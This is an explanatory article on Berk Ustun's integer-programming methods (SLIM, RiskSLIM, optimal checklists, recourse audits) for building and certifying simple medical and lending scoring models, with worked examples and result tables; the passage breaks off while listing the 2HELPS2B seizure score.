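# Berk Ustun's use of integer programming for trustworthy machine learning

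## What an integer program can prove

Berk Ustun is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who uses integer programming to build and audit predictive models for medicine, lending and criminal justice. Cynthia Rudin advised his doctorate at MIT. His thesis, *Simple linear classifiers via discrete optimization* (Ustun, 2017), presented two methods that he and Rudin had developed together. According to the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *Berk Ustun* page, he is an assistant professor there, previously held research positions at Google AI and Harvard, and co-founded Petal, a consumer credit company.

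An integer program is an optimization problem in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Ustun has used integer programs to train models simple enough to work out by hand: scoring systems and checklists, which give a yes-or-no answer, and risk scores, which give a probability. He has also used them to audit existing models, checking whether a person can change a decision and whether equally good models would decide differently. Each time, he writes the question as an integer program and passes it to a solver, which is general-purpose software such as CPLEX or Gurobi. If the solver finishes, it returns an answer and a proof that the answer is right.

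Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many standard training algorithms, including gradient-based ones, are heuristics, meaning that they often find a good solution but without a proof of how good it is.

### Variables, objective, constraints

The variables of an integer program are the choices to make, the objective is the number to minimize or maximize, and the constraints are conditions that every acceptable choice must meet. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that when the program trains a model, the variables are the model's parameters, the objective is its error on the data, and the constraints define which models are acceptable. A program is "mixed-integer" if some of its variables may be fractional.

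Take a clinic that has 10 minutes per patient for a screening questionnaire and three candidate questions. Question A takes 6 minutes and catches 10 of the 24 cases in the clinic's records. Questions B and C take 5 minutes each and catch 7 cases each. No two questions catch the same case. Let a, b and c equal 1 if the clinic asks the question and 0 if it does not:

```
minimize     24 − 10a − 7b − 7c      (cases missed)
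subject to   6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10       (minutes)
             a, b, c each 0 or 1
```

A natural heuristic is to pick questions in order of cases caught per minute. A comes first, with 1.67 against 1.4 for each of the others. A takes 6 minutes, and neither B nor C fits into the remaining 4, so the questionnaire misses 14 cases. We don't yet know whether a better questionnaire exists, but the best one cannot miss more than 14, so 14 is an upper bound on the optimum.

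The lower bound comes from the relaxation, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement. The clinic may now ask four-fifths of a question and catch four-fifths of the cases it would catch. No real questionnaire could do this, but the relaxed problem is much easier to solve. Every real questionnaire is still among the options, so the relaxed optimum is at least as good as the real one. Here it consists of all of A and 0.8 of B, which misses 24 − 10 − 5.6 = 8.4 cases.

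Anyone can check that bound by hand, given the multipliers 1.4 and 1.6. Multiplying the time constraint by 1.4 gives 8.4a + 7b + 7c ≤ 14, and multiplying a ≤ 1 by 1.6 gives 1.6a ≤ 1.6. Adding the two gives 10a + 7b + 7c ≤ 15.6. The left side is the number of cases caught, so every questionnaire that fits into 10 minutes misses at least 8.4 cases.

The optimality gap compares the two bounds. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2019) calculate it by subtracting the proven lower bound from the value of the best solution found, then dividing by that value. For the clinic, the gap is (14 − 8.4)/14, or 40%. At this point the clinic knows only that the optimum lies between 8.4 and 14, so the heuristic's questionnaire may be much less than 40% worse than the best one.

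### Branch-and-bound

To close the gap, the solver splits the problem into parts. In the procedure that Ustun and Rudin describe, it solves a relaxation over each part and splits the part again if the relaxed solution is fractional. It discards any part that has no feasible solution or that provably can't improve on the best solution found so far. Suppose it splits the clinic's problem on question A.

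1. **Without A.** B and C together take exactly 10 minutes and catch 14 cases, so they miss 10. The relaxation of this part already has a whole-number solution, which means that nothing in the part can beat it. The upper bound falls from 14 to 10. The lower bound is still 8.4, because of the part that the solver has not examined, and the gap is now 16%.
2. **With A.** The relaxation again takes 0.8 of B and misses 8.4. That is less than 10, so the solver cannot discard this part yet and splits it on B. A and B together need 11 minutes, which is infeasible. A without B leaves room for 0.8 of C, and the bound is 8.4 once more, so the solver splits on C. A and C together also need 11 minutes. A alone misses 14, which is worse than 10.

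No part of the search remains open, so the lower bound rises to 10 and the gap is zero. The record of the search, with a reason for closing each part, proves that no feasible solution is better than the one found. This proof is called a certificate of optimality. The solver had found the best questionnaire by the end of the first step, and the remaining steps were needed only to prove it optimal.

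### Three things to prove

A finished search is best known for proving that a solution is the best one, but it can also prove that no solution exists. Suppose the clinic's director demands a 10-minute questionnaire that misses at most 8 cases. The multipliers above rule this out, because they show that any such questionnaire misses at least 8.4. By a classical result called Farkas' lemma, whenever linear inequalities in fractional variables have no solution, some set of multipliers combines them into a contradiction. Whole-number variables make the proof harder. If the director demands at most 9 missed cases, no real questionnaire qualifies, but the relaxation still has a solution, so each part of the search needs its own contradiction. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025), which Ustun co-wrote, extends the lemma in this way by finding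 multipliers for every possible setting of the whole-number variables.

An audit's most important finding can be that the integer program has no solution. Ustun (2021) explains why in the abstract of his keynote *On Predictions without Recourse*. The program searches for actions that would change a person's prediction, so infeasibility shows that the person cannot change it and that the model has fixed it based on inputs beyond their control.

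An integer program can also prove facts about a whole set of models. Suppose the clinic would accept any 10-minute questionnaire that misses at most 14 cases, and wants to know how differently two acceptable questionnaires could treat the same people. The program now maximizes the number of cases on which they disagree. The maximum is all 24, because A alone catches ten people and B with C catches the other fourteen. Vidal and Ferry describe the same situation in real prediction tasks, where many models reach nearly identical accuracy while relying on different features. A proven maximum applies to every acceptable model, including those nobody trained, whereas an analyst who trained and compared a hundred of them could miss one that disagrees far more.

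All of these proofs hold only for the data, the model class and the constraints written into the program. The clinic's certificate covers 24 recorded cases, three questions and a 10-minute limit. Next year's patients may answer differently, and a fourth question might work better than the other three. Ustun and Rudin say that a certificate helps to judge how a requirement affects predictive performance when performance carries over to new data. They expect it to carry over for models as simple as theirs, and they recommend checking this by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of the data and testing on the rest. In an audit, a proof that an applicant has no way to get a loan can be valid for the program but still wrong if the auditor left out a change that the applicant could make.

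### Why insist on exact answers

In the risk-score paper, Ustun and Rudin give three reasons to solve a hard optimization problem when building a model for a hospital or a court.

Approximations reduce performance. The common way to get a model with whole-number points is to solve an easier problem and round the result. The clinic can try this with its relaxed solution, all of A and 0.8 of B. Rounding up gives A and B, which is infeasible because it takes 11 minutes. Rounding down gives A alone, which misses 14. In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, a 2018 paper for a general audience, Rudin and Ustun warn that rounded solutions tend to be infeasible or of low quality. They add that in regression models, small coefficients all round to zero, which loses part of the signal. An exact method has no rounding step, but it guarantees the best performance only on the training data. Experiments are needed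 to find out how much of the advantage remains on new patients.

Exact methods also let users impose requirements directly. A hospital may want a false positive rate below 20%, or a model that includes hypertension whenever it includes sex. In an integer program, users can express each requirement as one or more constraints. Standard methods have particular trouble limiting the false positive rate, because a method has to compute the rate to keep it under a limit. Ustun and Rudin (2015) explain in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* that methods that control accuracy through a smooth stand-in for the error can't do this. Users of those methods have to try many parameter settings and hope that one of the resulting models meets the limit.

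The last reason a proof of optimality matters is that it helps explain a poor result. Suppose the clinic's doctors insist on asking question A. The solver returns A alone, with 14 missed cases and a gap of zero. The clinic now knows that the doctors' requirement adds four missed cases, and that no better algorithm can avoid them while meeting it. With a heuristic, the clinic would know only that the result was poor. Rudin and Ustun apply this reasoning to the dispute over black-box models, whose workings users cannot follow. They argue that the optimality guarantees of their models make it possible to test whether an interpretable model exists that is as accurate as the black box. If the scoring system proven to be the best is less accurate, the cause is the form of the model or the requirements on it, and more training effort will not help.

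This last argument seems the hardest for advocates of heuristics to answer. A heuristic cannot show that no better solution exists, although a good one may well find the optimum and a carefully designed one may meet the requirements.

Ustun's papers from 2025 make the case in terms of safety. Lawless and colleagues argue that checking whether even one person can change a prediction takes an exhaustive search over combinations of features. Checking only the people in a dataset, they add, gives no guarantee about anyone else, so a developer may discover the problem only after deploying the model. But Ustun does not hold out for exactness everywhere. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, another paper he co-wrote, replace exhaustive enumeration with random sampling where features are continuous or the possible changes are too many to list. The price is a weaker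 conclusion. By their formula, an auditor who samples 299 feasible changes and sees none of them succeed can conclude, at a 5% error rate, that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would succeed. An infeasible integer program brings that figure down to none. (Even the sampling method uses small integer programs, to check that each sampled change is feasible.)

### The cost objection

Three questions allow eight possible questionnaires, and each further question doubles the number, so thirty questions allow more than a billion. Branch-and-bound skips most of them when its bounds are good, but nothing guarantees good bounds. Nobody knows a method that solves every integer program in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Integer programming is NP-hard, so no such method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also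 easy to solve.

This is a statement about the worst case, so a particular hospital's dataset may or may not be hard. Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hard problems are not necessarily intractable in practice. They cite analyses in which the leading solvers for mixed-integer linear programs became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to the present, through better algorithms and hardware combined. But if a solver has to try every combination, each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the work, so a millionfold speedup would let it handle only about twenty more variables in the same time.

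Justin and colleagues write that the strength of the relaxation, meaning how closely it approximates the whole-number problem, often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables or constraints. For example, the relaxation of the clinic's program stayed at 8.4 through two rounds of splitting. Every real questionnaire also satisfies a + b ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1, since A does not fit into 10 minutes with either of the others. With these two constraints added, the relaxed optimum becomes B and C, which miss exactly 10, and the solver has its proof without splitting. Ustun and Rudin also tighten the relaxation of their scoring-system program, using the fact that the points come from a small finite set, and report that this helps commercial solvers prove optimality quickly.

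How far such improvements can go depends on the problem. For linear regression models that may use only a limited number of features, Vidal and Ferry report that exact methods handled hundreds or a few thousand candidate features in 2016, and that a 2026 algorithm for graphics processors was tested on problems with up to 100,000. Those figures do not transfer directly to Ustun's scoring systems, because these also need whole-number points.

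A solver that runs out of time still returns the best solution it has found and a gap. If the clinic had stopped after the first step, it would have had the right questionnaire and a proof that no other could catch more than one extra case. But if an auditor's search stops before the solver either finds an action that changes the prediction or rules all of them out, the auditor still does not know whether the person can change it.

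## Training yes-or-no scoring systems and checklists

Doctors used scoring systems long before anyone trained them with an integer program. Experts chose the points for some of them by hand. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of a stroke, gives 2 points for an earlier stroke and 1 point for each of four other risk factors. Other scores came from rounding the coefficients of a statistical model. The developers of SAPS II, a score for the risk of dying in intensive care, fitted a logistic regression, multiplied its fractional coefficients by 10 and rounded them. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin quote this rule in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2014) and propose an alternative, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), an integer program that searches for the best whole-number points directly.

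### The SLIM program

A SLIM model adds up the points λ for a person's features x, together with a constant, and predicts yes if the total is positive. The true label y is +1 or −1, so y times the total is positive exactly when the model is right. In their 2015 paper, Ustun and Rudin choose the points by solving this problem:

```
minimize     (share of examples with yᵢ(λ·xᵢ) ≤ 0)
             + C₀ × (number of features used)
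             + ε × (sum of the absolute values of the points)
subject to   each λⱼ a whole number in a set range, such as −10 to 10
```

The first term is the 0–1 loss, the share of examples that the model classifies wrongly. C₀ is the penalty for each feature. At C₀ = 0.01, a feature has to lower the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. If C₀ is below 1/(NP), for N examples and P features, the penalty for using every feature is smaller than the loss from one error, so the optimal model never sacrifices training accuracy to be shorter. The last term only breaks ties. Doubling all the points changes no prediction, so this term favors smaller points, such as 1 and 1 over 2 and 2, and ε is small enough that the term never adds an error or a feature.

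The solver needs the errors in the form of linear constraints. Ustun and Rudin give each example a variable ψᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and require

```
Mᵢψᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(λ·xᵢ)
```

where γ is a small positive number such as 0.1. If the model gets example i wrong, the right side is positive and ψᵢ has to be 1. If the total is on the correct side by at least γ, ψᵢ can be 0, and the minimization makes it 0. The program then only has to add up the ψᵢ.

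Mᵢ must be large enough for ψᵢ = 1 to satisfy the constraint however wrong the total is, but an unnecessarily large Mᵢ weakens the relaxation, in which ψᵢ may be a fraction. For example, if the points and the constant must lie between −10 and 10, the lowest possible total for a patient with the disease who has three of the features is −40, so Mᵢ = 40.1 is enough. A wrong total of −2 then counts as at least 2.1/40.1, or about 0.05, of an error in the relaxation. If Mᵢ were a million, it would count as only about 0.000002 of an error, and the solver's lower bound would stay close to zero errors. Bounding the points therefore helps because the program can use the bounds to calculate the smallest safe Mᵢ for each example.

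The same variables express a hospital's requirements. To cap the false positive rate at 20%, the program requires the ψᵢ of the healthy patients to add up to at most 20% of the number of healthy patients. To limit the model to five features, it gives each feature a variable αⱼ that must be 1 if λⱼ is not zero, and requires the αⱼ to add up to at most five. If doctors know that a feature raises the risk, they restrict its points to 0 or more. They can also set a higher penalty for using an unreliable feature. Ustun and Rudin suggest raising the penalty by 0.05 if 5% of the feature's values were filled in with guesses.

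The lasso, a standard method for training models with few features, replaces both counts with quantities that are easier to optimize. It uses a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. This loss grows with the size of each mistake, so a few outliers can pull the model toward them. It also penalizes the total size of the coefficients instead of the number of features, and this penalty shrinks even the useful coefficients. The resulting coefficients are fractional and have to be rounded.

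### Screening for sleep apnea

Ustun and Rudin tested SLIM with the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital, using the records of 1,922 patients with 33 yes-or-no features. About 77% of the patients had obstructive sleep apnea. The doctors wanted the highest possible sensitivity (the share of apnea cases the model detects) under three conditions: a false positive rate of at most 20%, at most five features, and no points whose sign contradicted medical knowledge. The objective weighted one missed case as heavily as all the false positives together, so only the 20% cap limited false positives.

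They trained a final model on all the data and ten more for cross-validation, each for one hour on its own core of a 12-core machine. These are the average results on the held-out patients:

| Method | Features in final model | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Ridge | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |

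Elastic net and ridge are relatives of the lasso with different penalties. Ridge caught more cases than SLIM, but it could not drop features and broke the five-feature limit. Of the nine methods in the study, only SLIM, the lasso and elastic net produced a model that met all three conditions. Ustun and Rudin tried 39,000 settings for the lasso, 4.8% of which produced such a model, and needed only one setting for SLIM.

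The lasso model's false positive rate was less than half the allowed maximum, so the 32-point gap in sensitivity partly reflects that it predicted fewer positives. But Ustun and Rudin also compared the methods at false positive rates from 5% to 95%, still with at most five features, and SLIM had higher sensitivity than the lasso and elastic net throughout. The other two methods needed at least eight features to match it.

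The final SLIM model fits on a card:

```
age 60 or over         4 points
hypertension           4 points
BMI 30 or over         2 points
BMI 40 or over         2 more points
female                −6 points
Predict sleep apnea if the total is above 1.
```

A woman over 60 with hypertension and a BMI under 30 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the model predicts apnea. Ustun and Rudin's verbal summary of the model wrongly excludes her because it requires a BMI of at least 40 for every woman. The model actually predicts apnea for women who meet any two of these conditions: age of at least 60, hypertension, and BMI of at least 40. For men, it requires only one of age of at least 60, hypertension, or BMI of at least 30. Readers can find this small error by hand, which is a fair argument for models of this size.

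The competing models had fractional coefficients, which gave them more freedom than SLIM, but rounding could have made them much worse. For example, the final lasso model adds 0.13 for snoring and 0.12 for hypertension, subtracts 0.26 for women and 0.17 for everyone, and predicts apnea if the total is above zero. Only men who snore and have hypertension score above zero, with a total of 0.08. Rounding by the SAPS II rule changes the coefficients to 1, 1, −3 and −2. Those men then score exactly 0, so the model predicts apnea for nobody.

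The systematic review *Advancements in Obstructive Sleep Apnea Diagnosis and Screening Through Artificial Intelligence* compares a SLIM apnea model with STOP-BANG, a widely used questionnaire. The SLIM model had the higher positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate), so a positive result was stronger evidence of apnea. The ratio is about 2.9 for the SLIM results in the table.

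### From the training data to new patients

The doctors asked for at most 20% false positives. On held-out patients, the rate was 20.9% on average and 30.4% in the worst of the ten folds. Every training rate was 20% or lower, but the constraint applies only to the training data. Part of the excess is chance, because each fold held only about 44 people without apnea, so a single false positive moves the rate by more than two points.

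There is a reply from learning theory: a method that chooses from a small set of models cannot overfit very much. Ustun and Rudin use a standard bound. Let L be the set of allowed point vectors, and draw N examples at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in L satisfies

```
true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|L| − ln δ) / 2N )
```

In the apnea study, the coefficient of each of the 33 features could take 21 values and the constant could take 201, so ln|L| is about 106 and the margin at 95% confidence is about 17 percentage points. Restricting L to vectors that use at most five features lowers ln|L| to about 33 and the margin to about 10 points.

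That guarantee is loose and covers only overall error. For false positives, N is the number of patients without apnea, about 444, and the same calculation gives a margin of 20 points. A training rate of 19.6% therefore guarantees a true rate of no more than about 40%. The cross-validation results were much better than these worst cases. The bound applies to every model in L, however it was found, so a heuristic that searched the same small set would get the same margin. The exact solver can improve on the heuristic by finding a model with lower training error.

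The solver also often ran out of time before it could prove that the training error was the lowest possible. Ustun and Rudin do not report an optimality gap for the apnea models. They trained SLIM on eight public datasets, with 10 minutes per program, and the solver proved all models optimal on only four. Those four included a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 113 features but not one of 306 breast cancer patients with three features, so size does not explain the difference. A model without any errors exists for the mushroom data, so a lower bound near zero errors probably did little harm there. The breast cancer data has only about 1.9 million possible point vectors, and having a laptop check them all, in less than 10 minutes, would have been a better way to get a proof than solving the integer program.

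Ustun and Rudin found no sign that the missing proofs of optimality made the models worse. On a spam dataset where the solver did not prove every model optimal, SLIM had a test error of 6.3% with 34 features, and the lasso had 10.0% with 28. On a second breast cancer dataset, both had a test error of 3.4%, but SLIM used two features and the lasso used nine. The lasso did better on some datasets when the models were large, which Ustun and Rudin attribute to SLIM's restricted set of points. The experiments date from 2015, and a current solver would probably prove more of the models optimal.

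### Checklists

The rule for women in the apnea model is a checklist, which predicts yes when at least M of N conditions hold. SLIM can train a checklist if each condition is limited to 0 or 1 points. With a constant of −4, for instance, the total is positive when five or more conditions hold. Using equal points can reduce accuracy. Ustun and Rudin's checklist for the second breast cancer dataset used eight conditions and had a test error of 4.8%, compared with 3.4% for the scoring system with two features.

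Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, wrote a separate program for this case:

```
minimize     (missed cases) + W × (false alarms) + ε₁N + ε₂M
subject to   Bᵢzᵢ ≥ M − (items that apply to i)        for each case i
             Bᵢzᵢ ≥ (items that apply to i) − M + 1    for each non-case i
```

Here zᵢ marks an error, and Bᵢ serves the same purpose as Mᵢ in SLIM. If M is 3 and only two items apply to a sick patient, the right side of the first constraint is 1, which forces zᵢ to 1. W sets the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed case. The two small penalties break ties, first in favor of fewer items and then in favor of a lower M. A lower M is preferable because a nurse can stop checking as soon as M items apply.

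Training a checklist is easier than training a SLIM model because each item is worth only zero or one point, so Zhang and colleagues could let the program choose cutoffs as well. For blood pressure, for example, the program can use at most one of several candidate items with different thresholds. A fast heuristic supplies good starting checklists, and the solver works up from short checklists to longer ones, reusing what it proved for the shorter ones.

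They tested the method on seven clinical tasks, with at most eight items and 60 minutes of solving. The main rival was unit weighting, a heuristic that fits a logistic regression and keeps only the signs of its coefficients. For comparison they also trained ordinary logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on all the features. They balanced the classes, so guessing would give an error of 50%. The table shows test errors when each method could choose among several cutoffs, and the optimality gap of the exact checklist:

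| Task (patients) | Exact checklist | Unit weighting | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD (594) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (8,815) | 22.6% | 23.0% | 21.6% | 26.3% | 83.2% |
| Death after kidney failure (1,722) | 33.8% | 37.9% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 82.4% |
| Death in hospital (21,139) | 29.2% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 28.0% | 80.4% |
| PTSD (873) | 8.7% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
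| Readmission (9,766) | 33.9% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 36.6% | 73.4% |
| Heart disease (303) | 16.7% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 54.5% |

The exact checklist beat unit weighting on six tasks, but by more than two points on only two. One of those two wins, on kidney failure, disappears if unit weighting splits each feature at its median, which lowers unit weighting's error to 33.2%.

The gaps are more disappointing, because Zhang and colleagues present the gap as a way to tell whether a good enough checklist exists. It did this only for ADHD. For death in hospital, the training error was 29.6% and the gap 80.4%, so the solver had proved only that no allowed checklist has a training error below about 6%. A hospital that finds 29.6% too high cannot tell whether to give up on checklists or keep searching. Fixing M at 1, so that any single item triggers a yes, made the proofs easier, and the solver then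 certified three of the seven checklists. But the certified PTSD checklist had a test error of 16.2%, almost twice that of the uncertified one in the table.

Zhang and colleagues find that training performance tends to carry over to the test data, and for most of the tasks it does. The exception is heart disease with median cutoffs. The solver certified a checklist with a training error of 13.9%, but the test error was 28.8%, while unit weighting had 15.2% and 16.3%. (The paper gives 28.8% as the lowest and the highest error across the folds too, so this may be a misprint.)

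Fairness constraints are a harder test of whether requirements met in training also hold on new data. On the kidney data, Zhang and colleagues minimized false positives while limiting missed cases to 20%. They then added constraints for six groups defined by sex and race. False positive rates could differ by at most 15 points between any two groups, and no group could have more than 20% missed cases. In training, these constraints reduced the largest difference in false positive rates from 24.3 to 13.9 points but raised the overall rate from 43.9% to 52.2%. On the test data, the difference fell from 54.5 to 38.3 points, still more than twice the limit. For Black women, false positives fell from 100% to 83.3%, but missed cases rose from 25% to 50%. Those groups were probably tiny (five out of six people would give 83.3%), and meeting a constraint on so few people is weak evidence that it will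 hold for others.

The most practical result was a shorter PTSD questionnaire. The standard questionnaire has 20 questions and can take more than 10 minutes. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-question checklist that predicts PTSD if four or more items apply. It agreed with the full questionnaire for 90.9% of test patients but missed 6.3% of PTSD cases, above the 5% limit set in training. The optimality gap was 70.8%, so a better short form may exist, but a clinic could still use this one.

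### What followed

Other researchers have since used SLIM as a template. Vidal and Ferry use it as their worked example of an integer program for scoring systems, and they describe a 2024 method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the cutoffs of continuous features together with the points. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) first solves SLIM with C₀ = 0 to find the lowest possible error, then looks for fairer or shorter scoring systems with error close to that minimum. Two papers from 2026 keep the whole-number points but change the objective. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* optimizes how well the model ranks cases above non-cases. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* maximizes the benefit of true positives minus the harm of false positives.

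Work on checklists has partly moved away from exact methods. *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data* (2022) presents a method that learns the conditions as well as the choice of items and M. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the M-of-N form, because it is easy to remember and use at the bedside, but uses language-model agents to build the checklists.

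*Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024) replaces the integer program with gradient-based training. Each item has a probability of applying, and these probabilities determine the probability that at least M items apply, so training can adjust the whole model at once, but the method provides no certificate. On tabular sepsis data, its accuracy was 62.6%, close to the 63.0% of the 2021 integer program and the 63.7% of a later one. The method also works on images, text and time series, where a neural network has to produce the items. In detecting tumors from medical abstracts, it reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the 2021 program using a language model's outputs.

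Makhija and colleagues lost direct control over requirements with their own method. With the integer program, they could cap the difference in error rates between each pair of patient groups at five percentage points. Their method can only penalize the sum of the differences. The penalty reduced most of the differences, but the difference in missed cases grew slightly for one pair of groups.

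## Training risk scores, and what exact solutions cost

Doctors in an intensive care unit may choose different drugs for a patient with a 10% risk of a seizure and a patient with a 50% risk. A yes-or-no model cannot guide that choice because it doesn't estimate the risk. A risk score does this by adding up a patient's points and a constant, then converting the total s into a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, −1 means 27% and 2 means 88%.

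SLIM cannot train such a model, because the 0–1 loss depends only on whether each total is on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose 269 of 1,000 patients have a seizure, and the model is just a constant. With a constant of −1 or −5, the model predicts "no seizure" for everyone and makes 269 errors. But a constant of −1 gives each patient a risk of 26.9%, which matches the actual rate, while −5 gives a risk of 0.7%.

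The logistic loss tells the two constants apart. For a patient with true label y (+1 or −1) and total s, it is log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), which is close to zero if the model was confident and right and large if it was confident and wrong. The average over the 1,000 patients is 0.58 for −1 and 1.35 for −5. In their 2019 paper, Ustun and Rudin put this loss in place of SLIM's error count and named the resulting model RiskSLIM:

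```
minimize     average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(λ·xᵢ)))
             + C₀ × (number of features used)
subject to   each λⱼ a whole number in a set range, such as −5 to 5
```

Hospitals can add the same kinds of requirements as with SLIM. If they limit the number of features directly, they can set C₀ to a tiny value, such as one millionth, and the solver then searches for the lowest loss within the feature limit.

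The logistic loss is nonlinear, and Justin and colleagues note that mixed-integer programs are generally much easier to solve when they are linear. When Ustun and Rudin tried a commercial solver for nonlinear programs on synthetic data, it found no good model within six hours on problems with many examples or many features.

### Replacing the curve with planes

The logistic loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a plane that touches it at one point lies on or below it everywhere. Taking the highest of several such planes at each point gives a piecewise linear underestimate of the loss, and the minimum of this underestimate is a lower bound on the minimum loss. Ustun and Rudin's lattice cutting-plane algorithm runs branch-and-bound on the underestimate and improves it during the search. If the only variable is a constant, the planes are lines. Suppose the constant must lie between −5 and 5 and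 the solver starts with the line that touches the loss at 0.

1. The loss at 0 is 0.693, and the line rises by 0.231 per point. It is lowest at −5, so the solver computes the true loss there, 1.35, and adds a second line that touches the curve at −5.
2. The higher of the two lines is now lowest where they cross, at −1.32. That is not a whole number, so the solver splits the problem into constants of −2 or less and constants of −1 or more.
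3. Among constants of −1 or more, the lines are lowest at −1. The true loss there is 0.582, and the solver adds a third line. This line is almost flat but rises slightly to the left, which rules out −2 and everything below it. The first line rules out 0 and everything above it, because the loss there is at least 0.693. The solver has proved that −1 is optimal.

An older cutting-plane method also adds planes one at a time, but before adding each one it must solve an integer program to proven optimality, because otherwise its lower bound could be wrong. Every new plane makes the next program harder. On a synthetic problem with 50,000 examples and 20 features, this method stalled in its 86th round and still had a poor model after six hours. The lattice algorithm runs a single search and solves only linear relaxations. On the same problem, it found a score within 10% of the optimum after 9 minutes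 and the optimal score after 234 minutes, by which time it had added 11,665 planes. It used the rest of the six hours to narrow the optimality gap.

The algorithm scales well with the number of patients. SLIM needs an error variable for every patient, but RiskSLIM uses the patient data only to compute the height and slope of each new plane. Its integer program has 2d + 3 variables for d features, however many patients there are. In a test of the older method with 10 features, the solver's own time stayed roughly constant from a thousand to ten million patients, and the total time grew in proportion to the number of patients.

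Adding features increases computation far more. If points range from −5 to 5, each additional feature multiplies the number of possible models by 11, so 20 features allow almost 10²¹ models before counting the constant.

Ustun and Rudin therefore use heuristics inside the exact search. One takes a fractional solution and rounds one coefficient at a time, each time choosing the coefficient and direction that keep the objective lowest. Another, called polishing, changes one coefficient of a whole-number solution at a time until no single change lowers the objective. The good models these heuristics find let the solver discard more of the search space. A further technique calculates new bounds from known ones. For example, if the best objective so far is 0.40, no model can have a loss below 0.35, and each feature adds 0.01 to the objective, then the optimal model has at most five features.

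### Six datasets, twenty minutes each

Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on six public datasets. They limited each score to five features and points from −5 to 5, and allowed 20 minutes per program on one processor. They compared RiskSLIM with several heuristics, including the two in the table below. Rescaled rounding fits one penalized logistic regression, scales the coefficients so that the largest is 5, and rounds them. The pooled heuristic, which Ustun and Rudin devised, fits 1,100 regressions with different penalties, rounds and polishes each one, and keeps the best.

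Each cell gives the calibration error (the average difference between predicted risk and observed frequency) and the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), both on held-out data:

| Task (examples) | RiskSLIM | Pooled heuristic | Rescaled rounding | RiskSLIM's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (961) | 5.0%, 0.843 | 7.1%, 0.841 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 0% |
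| Poisonous mushrooms (8,124) | 1.8%, 0.989 | 4.6%, 0.986 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 0% |
| New bank account (41,188) | 1.3%, 0.760 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 3.5% |
| Rearrest (22,530) | 2.4%, 0.699 | 1.4%, 0.676 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 3.9% |
| Income over $50,000 (32,561) | 2.6%, 0.854 | 3.1%, 0.854 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 9.7% |
| Spam (4,601) | 11.7%, 0.928 | 16.3%, 0.913 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 27.8% |

The solver certified two of the six models. As with SLIM, the number of features does not explain which ones. The mushroom data has 113 features, but many models fit it well, which Ustun and Rudin say makes a near-optimal lower bound easy to find. The spam data has only 57 features, but its fractional values make the problem harder. Redundant features also slow the search by creating many equally good solutions that the solver has to examine.

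Rescaled rounding hurt calibration much more than AUC. If the largest coefficient is 1, rescaling multiplies every total by 5. A patient with a total of 1 and a predicted risk of 73% then has a total of 5 and a predicted risk of 99%. AUC depends only on the order of the patients, which hardly changes. Ustun and Rudin also refit the conversion from totals to probabilities for the rounded models. This improved calibration, but in some models patients with a higher total could still have a lower observed risk.

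Much of the AUC that rescaled rounding lost relative to RiskSLIM seems to have come from the choice of features and not from the rounding. On the breast cancer and rearrest data, where the two methods had almost the same AUC, rescaled rounding's final model used all five allowed features. On the other four datasets, its model used two to four features, and its AUC was 0.04 to 0.06 lower than RiskSLIM's.

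A model can also have a low calibration error without distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk people. On the bank data, rounding without rescaling set every coefficient except the constant to zero. The final model gave everyone a risk of 11.9%, and 11.3% of people opened an account, so its calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%. But its AUC was 0.5, the same as random guessing.

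The pooled heuristic is the stronger alternative to RiskSLIM. The two tied on the bank data, and on the income data the heuristic's final model had a slightly lower training loss, 0.383 against 0.385. RiskSLIM's model was therefore not optimal, though this contradicts no certificate because the exact search had not finished. The solver's 9.7% gap still gives a useful lower bound. No allowed model can have a loss below about 0.348, so the heuristic's loss is at most about 10% higher than the best possible.

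### Predicting seizures

RiskSLIM's best-known product came from a collaboration with Massachusetts General Hospital. Neurologists monitor brain-injured patients by continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, and look for patterns that precede seizures. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, has six items:

```
any EEG pattern faster than 2 Hz                 1 point
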